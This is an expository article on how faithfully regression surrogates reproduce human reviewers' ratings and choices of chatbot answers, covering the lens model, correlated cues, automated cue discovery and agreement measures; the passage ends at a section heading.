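# How faithfully simple surrogate models reproduce human reviewers' judgments of AI outputs

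## What it means to model a reviewer

Companies that build AI chatbots have people, called reviewers, score the chatbots' answers on a scale or read two answers and pick the better one. To find out what reviewers respond to, researchers often fit a simple statistical model, usually a linear or logistic regression, that predicts the judgments from measurable properties of the answers. The measured properties are called cues ("features" in machine-learning papers), and the fitted model is called a surrogate for the reviewer.

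Suppose a reviewer scores 200 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. An analyst counts the words in each answer, checks what share of its factual claims are right, and grades its tone from cold to warm. She regresses the scores on length, accuracy and tone, and the resulting formula closely predicts his scores on fifty more answers. Accuracy has the largest of the three coefficients, but that does not necessarily mean the reviewer values accuracy most.

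### The two formulas

For ratings, the surrogate is a weighted sum:

$$y_i = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + b_2 x_{i2} + b_3 x_{i3} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, and $x_{i1}$, $x_{i2}$ and $x_{i3}$ are that answer's length, accuracy and tone. The constant $b_0$ is the predicted rating when all three cues are zero. Each of the other $b$'s is a captured weight, which is how many points the predicted rating changes when its cue rises by one unit and the other two stay fixed. The last term, $e_i$, is the error, the actual rating minus the predicted one. The analyst chooses the $b$'s that minimize the sum of the squared errors. She usually puts the cues on a common scale first, by subtracting each cue's average and dividing by its standard deviation, because a weight per word and a weight per correct claim can't be compared directly.

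Suppose she finds $b_0 = 60$ and weights of 6 for length, 12 for accuracy and 3 for tone. An average answer scores 60. An answer one standard deviation longer scores 66, but if it is also half a standard deviation less accurate, it scores 60 again. In a weighted sum like this, enough extra length can always make up for errors.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, fitted an equation of this kind to 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 language models. Up to four models answered the same prompt, and the equation has a separate constant for each conversation, so it compares each answer only with the others in the same conversation. It also adjusts for which model wrote the answer and where on the screen it appeared. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. Lists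 and headings went with 1.93 more points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer.

When the reviewer chooses between two answers, A and B, there is no rating to predict, only a probability:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = w_1(x_{A1}-x_{B1}) + w_2(x_{A2}-x_{B2}) + w_3(x_{A3}-x_{B3})$$

The $x$'s are again length, accuracy and tone, now for A and for B, the $w$'s are the captured weights, $d$ is A's weighted lead over B, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The probability of choosing A is one half when $d$ is zero and approaches one as $d$ grows. With a weight of 0.4 on length, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival is chosen about 60% of the time. Each extra unit of A's lead on a cue multiplies the odds of choosing A by $e^{w}$, where $w$ is that cue's weight.

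Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied this logistic form to votes from a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Their regression gives every model a strength score, as in the standard Bradley–Terry method of ranking competitors from wins and losses, and adds differences in length and formatting as further cues. They divide the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so twenty extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length was the dominant style cue. In a later version that added tone and emoji, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient was 0.2381 for answer length and 0.0290 for headers.

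### Three claims about one formula

The analyst could claim that her surrogate predicts the reviewer's judgments. She could also claim that its weights match how much length, accuracy and tone influence him. Or she could claim that he thinks the way the formula works, by assessing the three cues, weighing each and adding the results. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, but it is easy to cite the same good fit for all three.

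Prediction is the easiest to check. The analyst holds back some answers, predicts their ratings and compares the predictions with the reviewer's actual ratings. How closely they match is the surrogate's agreement with the reviewer, which can be very high. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, reported on two people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information about each person. Weighted sums of that information correlated .937 and .837 with their judgments in a cross-validation sample. Ratings of chatbot answers are harder to predict because a page of prose gives a reader much more to react to than nine entries on a profile. In the PRISM ratings, the full equation of Chen and colleagues accounted for about 26% of the variance among answers to the same prompt, and model identity and screen position alone accounted for 19.5%.

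Predicting a reviewer's ratings well does not show that a model weights cues as the reviewer does. A cue's influence is how much the rating would change if someone altered that cue and nothing else in the answer. A regression fitted to unaltered answers has no examples of such a change. Because the cues in those answers rise and fall together, the regression will give weight to any cue that improves the prediction, including one the reviewer ignores.

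Hoffman borrowed textbook figures to show how this happens, and they fit the case of a reviewer who rewards useful text in a chatbot's answers and skips boilerplate such as standard disclaimers. The analyst measures each answer's total length and its amount of boilerplate. Total length correlates .40 with the reviewer's ratings, boilerplate correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. The regression gives total length a weight of .80 and boilerplate a weight of −.566. Adding boilerplate to the regression raises the correlation between its predictions and the ratings from .40 to .566, because subtracting boilerplate from total length leaves the useful text. Anyone who reads the weights as a description of the reviewer will wrongly conclude that he dislikes boilerplate, which he never reads. Hoffman pointed out that such a weight can appear even for information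 the judge did not have.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming evaluators' preferences are linear when they are not can seriously distort conclusions about which criteria matter more. A less dangerous mismatch occurs when a reviewer's scores vary at random. The scores are hard to predict, but a regression on enough of them can still get the weights roughly right. Agreement and weight recovery (how close the surrogate's weights come to the real influences) are therefore separate measures of faithfulness, and a surrogate can do well on one but badly on the other.

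### Hoffman's argument about thinking

Suppose now that prediction is perfect. Hoffman argued that even this would not reveal how the judge thinks. If $X + Y$ predicts someone's judgments from two cues, then so does

$$\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

because the expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$. With $X = 3$ and $Y = 4$, one person adds and gets 7. Another squares both numbers, adds twice their product, reaches 49 and takes the root, which is also 7. They have done quite different work and they hand in the same rating, so no quantity of ratings could tell them apart. (The match requires that $X + Y$ is not negative, a condition that Hoffman left unstated. At $X = -5$ and $Y = 2$ the sum is −3 and the root is +3. Word counts never cause this problem, but cues measured from their average can.)

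Hoffman called a regression fitted to judgments a "paramorphic representation" because it can describe the judgments accurately while the process that produced them remains unknown. He took the term from mineralogy. A chemical analysis can correctly identify a crystal as calcium carbonate (CaCO₃), and the formula helps predict how the crystal will behave in other tests. But two crystals with that formula can have different internal structures, as calcite and aragonite do, and a mineralogist can tell them apart by their optical properties. Aragonite can turn into calcite over time, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of aragonite.

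He did not consider this a failing, because he thought a model was scientifically adequate if it predicted well and led to testable consequences, whether or not it resembled anything inside the judge.

In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for an overall pattern and counted some pairs of scores only when both were extreme. This is called configural judgment, where the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. A formula based on his description, with products of the paired scores and less emphasis on middling values, correlated .88 with his ratings. A plain weighted sum, which left out the patterns he described, correlated .91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are. That may be so, but by Hoffman's own argument, we can't conclude from the .91 that the psychologist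 was adding, because ratings based on patterns can still lie close to a weighted sum.

Kenneth Hammond, who had introduced regression to the study of clinical judgment, was less careful. He wrote with colleagues in 1964 that clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure". By 1996 he counted his emphasis on regression among his sins, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, had already made roughly the right distinction between predicting judgments and explaining them. He wrote that there was little controversy about the power of these models to predict clinicians' judgments, but that researchers who used them to explain how clinicians combine cues did so "probably somewhat inappropriately".

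### The lens model

The method grew out of research on perception. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, developed the lens model to explain how people judge the size or distance of an object from fallible signs, although Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. The model places visible cues between a quality that a person cannot observe directly and the person's judgment of it. The person has to infer the quality from these cues, which are only loosely tied to it and often tied to one another.

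Hammond carried this picture over to clinical psychology in 1955. His student Todd had asked ten clinicians to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had also taken a standard IQ test, which gave Hammond a criterion, an independent measure of the truth that the clinicians were trying to judge. Their estimates had a median correlation of .47 with it. Hammond then fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients, using four Rorschach scores as cues, and predicted that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation was .85. So the formulas followed the clinicians much more closely than the clinicians followed the truth, and a surrogate that agrees well with a reviewer will tend to reproduce his mistakes as well. (Hammond and others later worked out the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into its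 sources.)

Often there is no criterion, meaning no known outcome to check a judgment against. Another of Hammond's students, Herring, had clinicians judge how patients responded to surgical anaesthesia, and without a criterion Hammond could only compare the clinicians' regressions with each other. Dhami and Mumpower trace policy capturing to work of this kind. Policy capturing estimates how a person weighs cues by regressing many of that person's judgments on them, and "policy" was one early name for the resulting set of weights. Some chatbot ratings have a criterion, such as whether a sum in an answer is correct, but ratings of whether an explanation was helpful do not.

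The lens also changes how one should interpret a captured weight. Readers cannot see informativeness directly, so they have to infer it from other cues. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The association was modest, at a standardised 0.09, but it was only 0.01 for the density of numbers and names, the cue designed to measure informational content. The 5.56 points for length therefore have at least two explanations. People may like long answers, or they may take length as a sign of substance. Both explanations predict the same ratings for ordinary answers, but different ratings for answers padded with obvious filler.

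### Why AI developers need the distinction

Developers use human choices to train their models, often through a reward model, a large network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human choices are also used to rank finished models. For example, the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) is based on users' side-by-side choices, with a Bradley–Terry regression that controls for length, formatting and loading time. A quirk in reviewers' preferences can therefore affect both how a model behaves and how its quality is measured.

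Surrogates are one way to look for such quirks. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used one to audit seven feedback datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features that people can name, then used logistic regression to predict the choices from those features. With about four active features per comparison, the regression achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. In the Arena votes, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, controlling for length. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples behind this pattern and reported a 37% gain on a safety benchmark.

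Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure these features cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it does. That is a good defence for their purpose, because someone who wants to know what a model may learn from a set of votes needs to know what predicts the votes, and does not need to settle the claim about weights first.

Correcting a leaderboard for style requires a stronger assumption. When Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The new order ranks models by substance only if the length coefficient measures just a preference for length. The researchers warn that it may not. Writing out reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction could then penalize a model for the reasoning that improved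 its answer.

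## Choosing which outputs to show and which properties to measure

Longer chatbot answers often contain more reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether people reward the length or the reasoning. An analyst can write cases in which length and accuracy vary independently, or show unedited chatbot answers and accept that the cues are correlated.

### Designed cases and natural ones

To design cases that vary three cues, the analyst writes eight answers to one question, one for each combination of length (short or long), accuracy (accurate or inaccurate) and tone (warm or cold). Each level of a cue appears equally often with each level of the others, so the cues are uncorrelated, and the weight on length comes from comparing short and long answers with the same mix of accuracy and tone. This comes close to measuring each cue's influence directly, because the analyst has changed one cue and held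 the others steady. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five cues at three levels each make 243 answers, so researchers often show a balanced subset. A subset requires fewer judgments, but some effects of cue combinations then can't be distinguished from effects of single cues.

*A Review and Analysis of the Policy-Capturing Methodology in Organizational Research* (Karren and Barringer, 2002) and *Conducting Studies of Decision Making in Organizational Contexts* (Aiman-Smith, Scullen and Barr, 2002), two tutorials on policy capturing, weigh the benefits of varying properties independently against realism. Showing every combination of properties may require a 600-word answer that contains one fact, or an affectionate reply to a question about spreadsheet formulas. Reviewers seldom see such answers and may not judge them by their usual standards. Length is also hard to vary on its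 own, because lengthening an answer means adding facts, repetition or filler. The weight estimated for length therefore partly reflects the reviewer's reaction to whatever the analyst added.

The form of the cases can change how reviewers judge them. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), forty recruiters judged suitability for an interview from 60 résumés or from corresponding profiles. The cues accounted for more of the variance in the profile judgments, and recruiters agreed with one another more about profiles. But they also used the cues differently, so the weights from profiles did not carry over to real résumés, and choosing the format by fit alone would have been a mistake. This is a good reason not to have reviewers rate a table of properties in place of an answer. The study compared two ways of presenting applicants, so it doesn't show the effect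 of making the cues uncorrelated.

Brunswik thought researchers should sample situations from the environment in which a person normally works, just as they sample people from a population. He called this representative design, and Hammond later championed it, as Dhami and Mumpower recount. With natural outputs, the cues keep their usual ranges and combinations, and the reviewer does his usual job. But cues that occur together make their weights harder to estimate. If long answers are nearly always more accurate, few cases in the sample can show whether the reviewer cares about length or accuracy.

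Chatbot answers also have no single natural environment, because someone has to choose the models and how to prompt them. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, another public dataset, whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to write four answers with "diverse values", and differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned environmental issues. Movva and colleagues call the ways paired answers differ a dataset's measurable preferences, and the differences that predict people's choices its expressed preferences. If every pair consists of two secular answers or two traditional ones, people's votes can't show which kind they prefer. An analyst can check for this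 before paying for any judgments.

As a compromise between the two kinds of case, the analyst can generate many more answers than she needs, measure their cues, and keep those that break the usual pattern, such as long inaccurate answers and short accurate ones. A chatbot really wrote every answer, although the mix is unusual. Choosing answers by their measured cues does not bias the weights if the reviewer really adds up those cues. Choosing this way also lets her favour answers with extreme values, which are more informative. Movva and colleagues estimated how much individual reviewers preferred paragraphs to lists, using at most 16 conversations per reviewer. When they had few conversations per reviewer, picking those whose answers differed most on this cue improved predictions more than picking at random.

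A researcher who changes the mix of outputs has to be careful about which weights she applies to ordinary answers, because standardized weights can change even when the reviewer's way of rating doesn't. A standardized weight is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted rating changes when a cue rises by one standard deviation. Suppose a reviewer's rating is the sum of two cues, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the cues are uncorrelated, each has a standardized weight of 0.71. If they correlate at 0.7, the ratings spread out more and each standardized weight falls to 0.54. The raw weights, in rating points per unit of cue, are 1 in both cases.

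An experiment in *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) found this pattern in 14 people who judged cases under three sets of cue correlations. Their standardized weights shifted with the correlations, but their raw weights did not change significantly. Fourteen people is a small sample for showing that raw weights stay the same, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

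### How many judgments a weight needs

Correlated cues also make weights less precise. A weight's standard error is roughly how far it would typically stray from its long-run value if the analyst repeated the study. For the standardized weight of cue $j$ it is

$$SE_j = \sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{(n-k-1)(1-R_j^2)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments and $k$ is the number of cues. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the ratings that the regression accounts for, and $R_j^2$ is the share of cue $j$'s variance that the other cues can predict. In a fully crossed design, $R_j^2$ is zero.

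Suppose one reviewer makes 50 judgments, the regression has five cues and an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the other cues predict 30% of the variance in length. The standard error for length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{44 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.13$$

If the weight itself comes out at 0.30, its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55, so length could be almost irrelevant to the reviewer or the main thing he responds to. To bring the standard error down to 0.05, the analyst needs about 290 judgments. The requirement rises steeply when the other cues predict more of length:

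| Share of length predictable from the other cues | Standard error with 50 judgments | Judgments needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully crossed design) | 0.11 | 206 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 292 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 506 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 2,006 |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer needs nearly ten hours to make 290 judgments. The PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed average about 21 per person, which would give a standard error of 0.22 in the example above. Researchers often fit one pooled model, with a single set of weights for all reviewers, largely because it is hard to collect enough judgments from each person. Pooling helps somewhat less than the formula suggests, because the formula treats all judgments as independent, and ratings by the same person or in the same conversation tend to be similar.

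Each extra cue makes things worse in two ways. It lowers $n-k-1$ by one, which hardly matters with 290 judgments, and it usually raises $R_j^2$ for the cues already in the model, which can matter a lot. Adding the number of paragraphs to a regression that already has the number of words may ruin the estimate for both. (The formula is for ratings. Logistic regression on choices needs a different one, but correlated cues inflate the uncertainty there too.)

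### Showing some answers twice

An $R^2$ of 0.5 leaves half the variance in the reviewer's scores unexplained, and the analyst can't tell why from the regression. The reviewer may be responding to something the analyst didn't measure, or he may be inconsistent, giving the same answer 70 on Monday and 55 on Thursday. Better cues would help only with the first problem.

She can separate the two by showing him some answers twice. The correlation between his first and second scores is his reliability. If it is 0.78, roughly 78% of the variance in his scores is stable, and better cues or a better formula could still account for another 28 percentage points. If it is 0.5, the regression already accounts for all the stable variance, so looking for more cues would not help.

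Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, found that only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies reported how consistently people judged the same case on two occasions. The average reliability in those 164 studies was .78. Researchers whose participants were inconsistent had less reason to report reliability, so the true average may well be lower.

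Thirty repeated answers are enough for a rough estimate of a reviewer's consistency. If his first and second scores correlate at 0.78, the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.89. The analyst should scatter the repeats and leave a long gap before each one, because a reviewer who remembers an answer may also remember his score, which would make him look more consistent than he is. The risk is greater with prose than with rows of numbers. When the reviewer chooses between two answers, the analyst can swap their left and right positions on half the repeats, which also shows whether he favours one side.

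### Cues written by hand and cues scored by a model

The simplest cues are counts a short program can make, such as the number of words, headings, or phrases like "I'm unable to help". The text measures in Chen and colleagues' PRISM regression are of this kind. A program assigns the same value to a given answer every time, and anyone can check how the value was calculated. But a count can fail to measure what it is meant to, as the density of numbers and names did in the PRISM data.

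The analyst can have a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 on qualities that can't be counted, such as readability or warmth. Compositional preference models, which predict people's preferences from such scores, used 14 qualities that experts had written down. But each score is itself a judgment, and the model's preferences may differ from people's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three language models' choices between pairs of answers with people's votes on the same pairs. On general conversations, the models agreed with people about 70% of the time. On Reddit replies about academic and legal questions, the one model tested agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. So the analyst should ask for narrow properties such as "gives a concrete example", because a score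 for "quality" will reflect the model's own preferences, and she would then be using those to explain the reviewer's.

Narrow scores can also be wrong. Wedgwood and colleagues list a preference for wordy text among the known biases of language-model judges. If the model gives long answers higher clarity scores, the weight on clarity will include some of the effect of length. The scores also contain random error, which usually shrinks a cue's weight and shifts part of it to correlated cues that the analyst measured better. Length therefore tends to gain weight at the expense of accuracy, because a program counts length exactly while a model scores accuracy roughly.

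With either source, someone has to think of the cue first.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva and colleagues built their method to find cues that nobody had thought of. The method first uses a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then subtracts answer B's list from answer A's. Together, the 1,536 differences carry a lot of information about how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret any one of them on its own.

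A sparse autoencoder then tries to rebuild the differences from a much shorter list:

$$e_A - e_B \approx z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_{32} v_{32}$$

The $e$'s are the two embeddings. Each $v$ is a pattern of 1,536 numbers that the autoencoder learns from the whole dataset, and each $z$ is how strongly that pattern appears in this pair. Training allows only about four of the 32 $z$'s to be nonzero in an average pair, on the assumption that two answers differ in only a few ways. As a result, each pattern tends to represent one recurring contrast, such as a refusal versus a full reply. A positive $z$ means A has more of the property, and a negative $z$ means B does.

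To name each pattern, the researchers gave a language model five pairs with large values of $z$ and had it describe what set the two answers apart. They did this with five sets of examples and kept the best of the five descriptions. To choose it, they asked a second model which answer in each of 300 new pairs fitted the description better, scoring A as +1, B as −1 and neither as 0. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the pattern's actual values. They dropped every pattern whose best description had no statistically significant correlation after a strict correction for testing many patterns at once.

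On average, 19.6 of the 32 patterns passed the test, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, an older way of compressing data. The test is fairly easy, because with 300 pairs and 32 patterns, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity across all the patterns was 0.33, so a name like "refuses user's request" only loosely describes the number that went into the regression. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at example pairs before relying on a name.

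The last step is a logistic regression of people's choices on a pattern's values, controlling for the difference in word count because several patterns are otherwise just proxies for length. The researchers fit a separate regression for each pattern, so the reported effects do not adjust for the other patterns, and two overlapping patterns can both appear to explain the same votes. The overlap was not severe, since 47 of 50 patterns remained significant when the researchers put the ten strongest from each of five datasets into joint regressions.

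People's votes enter only at this last step, which is why the method can list a dataset's measurable preferences before anyone has voted.

### What the method found

The seven datasets were LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, a collection of Reddit posts with their upvotes, and three sets made for training models (HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture). Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. An analyst would therefore need another way to measure how much reviewers care about accuracy.

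To see how much the 32 patterns miss, the researchers trained a reward model on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random pair in which A won above a random pair in which A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the patterns averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The patterns achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored 0.789, a regression on the full embeddings 0.647 and the patterns 0.587, so most of the loss occurred before the autoencoder was applied. Across the five datasets, the patterns kept 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing.

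Some of the expressed preferences were familiar. In Community Alignment, being direct and relevant raised an answer's chance of winning by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Most others were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same properties in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so contradictory preferences can cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways.

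The choice of outputs can produce a misleading weight. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The model had been told to write answers with diverse values, and it brought up eco-friendly travel with people who wanted an itinerary. The weight is therefore poor evidence that these reviewers don't care about the environment, especially since 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. Although it summarizes their votes fairly, it is a poor guide to how they would judge an answer to a question about recycling.

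Some Community Alignment reviewers also explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active patterns. For four randomly chosen inactive patterns, the figure was 33.3%, which means that many of the pattern descriptions are general enough to match an explanation by chance.

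### Other ways to discover cues

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices, without using embeddings. Movva and colleagues compared ten cues from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and for the other cues, 43 of their own 50 cues significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and missed LMArena voters' preference for formatted answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, more of its cues than those from Movva and colleagues' method stayed significant when one regression included both sets.

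In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) look for properties that describe the texts well, regardless of how people judge them. A language model compares each text with five others and proposes yes-or-no properties that set it apart. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers drop any property that fewer than 5% of the texts have. They then build a list by repeatedly adding the property that most helps a second language model predict the wording of the texts. To apply the list to human preferences, they have a model score every answer from 1 to 10 on each property, and drop properties whose scores have a standard deviation below 1. This last filter is sensible because if a property hardly varies, its weight can't be estimated precisely, but a rare and serious fault could fail both filters.

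Bravansky and colleagues compared their discovered cues with the 14 expert-written qualities from compositional preference models. On HH-RLHF, the experts' list predicted 68.9% of choices correctly, 14 discovered cues predicted 65.5%, and 50 discovered cues predicted 68.1%. On the Reddit data, the figures were 65.9%, 65.8% and 67.9%, in the same order. The experts' list is evidently quite hard to improve on. Bravansky and colleagues also drew their cues only from answers that people had preferred, so they could easily have missed a property found mainly in rejected answers.

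None of these methods lets people's choices shape the patterns, as training a predictor would. Wedgwood and colleagues tested that approach, with a language model's choices as the target. They compared five methods, each producing 32 candidate cues, on 27,734 pairs. The sparse autoencoder on embedding differences gave 18 cues with acceptable descriptions and an AUC between 0.61 and 0.66. Cues from inside a neural network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had an acceptable description. Their screen was also more lenient than that of Movva and colleagues, because it tested each description on 100 pairs in which the cue was strong, while Movva and colleagues included pairs in which it was faint.

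A more demanding screen comes from Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. A language model reads two texts at a time and names the ways in which they differ and which text is stronger on each. Another call to a model groups these remarks into shared cues. The researchers then treat the remarks as noisy data about how much of each cue every text has:

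$$P(\text{mentions cue } k) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh \Delta_k)+\gamma_k\big)$$

$$P(\text{calls the first text stronger, if it mentions } k) = \sigma(\Delta_k+\beta)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\Delta_k$ is the first text's true lead on cue $k$. The term $\log(2\cosh \Delta_k)$ grows with the size of the lead, whichever text is ahead, so a cue the model doesn't mention counts as evidence that the texts are similar on it. The constant $\gamma_k$ is the model's general tendency to mention cue $k$, and $\beta$ is its bias towards whichever text comes first.

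Fitting these equations gives each text a score on every cue and provides two checks on each cue. The first is a condition number, which is high when the comparisons barely determine some of the scores. The second is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than estimation error. The researchers set a cut-off for each check in advance and discard any cue that fails either one.

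They tested this on 200 artificial cover letters planted with 16 properties, such as years of experience or knowledge of Python. Their method recovered all 16. A strong language model that read all the letters at once and proposed its own cues recovered 13, and averaging several rounds of scoring did not recover the other three. The screen removed 11 of 32 candidate cues, and the remaining 21 still covered every planted property. The test was easier than one on real text would be, because the researchers had kept the planted properties nearly uncorrelated with each other and only weakly related to length.

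Arnaudo and colleagues then turned to a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The method found 29 cues in 300 exchanges, and 16 passed the screen. They used the cues to predict which of two replies had persuaded the poster, in 800 pairs they had set aside. The predictions were right 62.1% of the time with the 16 cues and 62.6% with all 29, so the 13 discarded cues had added very little. Accuracy was 63.75% with an older set of 3,205 hand-built text measures and 59.25% with word count alone. The margins of error on all these figures overlap.

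## Measuring how well the surrogate predicts the reviewers

In the Reddit test, the model with 16 cues picked out the persuasive reply 62.1% of the time. How good that is depends on how often a perfect model would have been right, which is usually well below 100% because people often judge the same text differently the second time.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a reviewer scores four answers to one prompt 80, 60, 50 and 30, and a surrogate predicts 62, 64, 50 and 44. Explained variance, written $R^2$, compares the surrogate's errors with the errors of someone who always guesses the reviewer's average score:

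$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a rating, $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's prediction of it and $\bar{y}$ is the average rating, 55. The surrogate's squared errors add up to 536 and those of the constant guess to 1,300, so $R^2$ is 0.59. On new judgments, $R^2$ is negative if the surrogate does worse than the constant guess.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the surrogate puts in the same order as the reviewer. Analysts usually drop pairs that the reviewer scored equally. The four answers make six pairs, and the surrogate orders five correctly, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. It wrongly puts the 60-point answer ahead of the 80-point one. Top-choice accuracy is how often the answer that the surrogate scores highest for a prompt is also the one the reviewer scores highest. Here the two top answers differ. Guessing among four answers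 would match the reviewer's top choice 25% of the time.

Another surrogate predicts 95, 75, 65 and 45. It orders every pair correctly and finds the favourite, but its $R^2$ is only 0.31 because each prediction is 15 points too high. This error wouldn't matter to a developer who wants to pick the best of four drafts, but it would to one who wants to block every answer that reviewers would score below 40.

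The measures also differ in how impressive they look. If predictions and ratings roughly follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the surrogate explains 25% of the variance and orders 67% of pairs correctly. The 25% alone may make the surrogate seem nearly useless, and readers who see only the 67% may forget that random guessing would order half of all pairs correctly.

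Pairwise accuracy ignores how large a lead the surrogate predicts for one output over the other, so it can miss damage to a model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the labels that reward models learn from. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal, but pairwise accuracy hardly changed. The corruption probably shrank the predicted leads without reversing many of them. An analyst can guard against this by also checking the surrogate's probabilities against reviewers' choices. Among pairs where the surrogate gives output A a 90% chance of being preferred, reviewers should choose A about 90% of the time.

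Agreement on averages can be much higher than agreement on single judgments. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later and had each of them talk to four models. They then gave the language model GPT-4o each person's profile and the same four transcripts, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. Across all participants, its strength scores for the four models correlated 0.99 with the scores from people's own rankings. Yet it named a participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Individual errors cancel out in an average, and a regression benefits from this as much as a language model does. (Even with a correlation of 0.99, GPT-4o put the top two models in the wrong order.)

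### Which judgments to hold out

A regression fitted to pure noise will still seem to explain some of it. With $n$ judgments and $k$ cues, its $R^2$ on those same judgments averages $k/(n-1)$. For 50 judgments, that is 10% with five cues and 24% with twelve. The analyst can subtract an estimate of this inflation or test the surrogate on judgments left out of the fit. Hoffman did both for his two judges of intelligence. The correlations he corrected by formula were .948 and .829, close to the .937 and .837 he found with new profiles.

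Such formulas assume that the analyst chose her cues before looking at the judgments. If she drew the cues from people's choices, she has to repeat the search for cues without the held-out people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study where 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. A language model read some of the participants' choices and proposed cues that might explain them. The researchers divided the participants into five groups, and each time they held out a group, they had the language model propose a new list of cues from the other four.

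The analyst should choose which data to hold out based on how the surrogate will be used. To predict how the same reviewers will judge future answers, she can hold out a few conversations from each of them. To predict the judgments of new reviewers, she has to hold out all the data from some reviewers, or the surrogate may score better because it has learned their habits. She should keep all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split, because an easy or annoying prompt can raise or lower all their ratings. If she wants to score an unreleased model, she should hold out every answer from some of the existing models. Splitting the answers at random meets none of these requirements and will usually give the surrogate the highest score.

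### The noise ceiling for ratings

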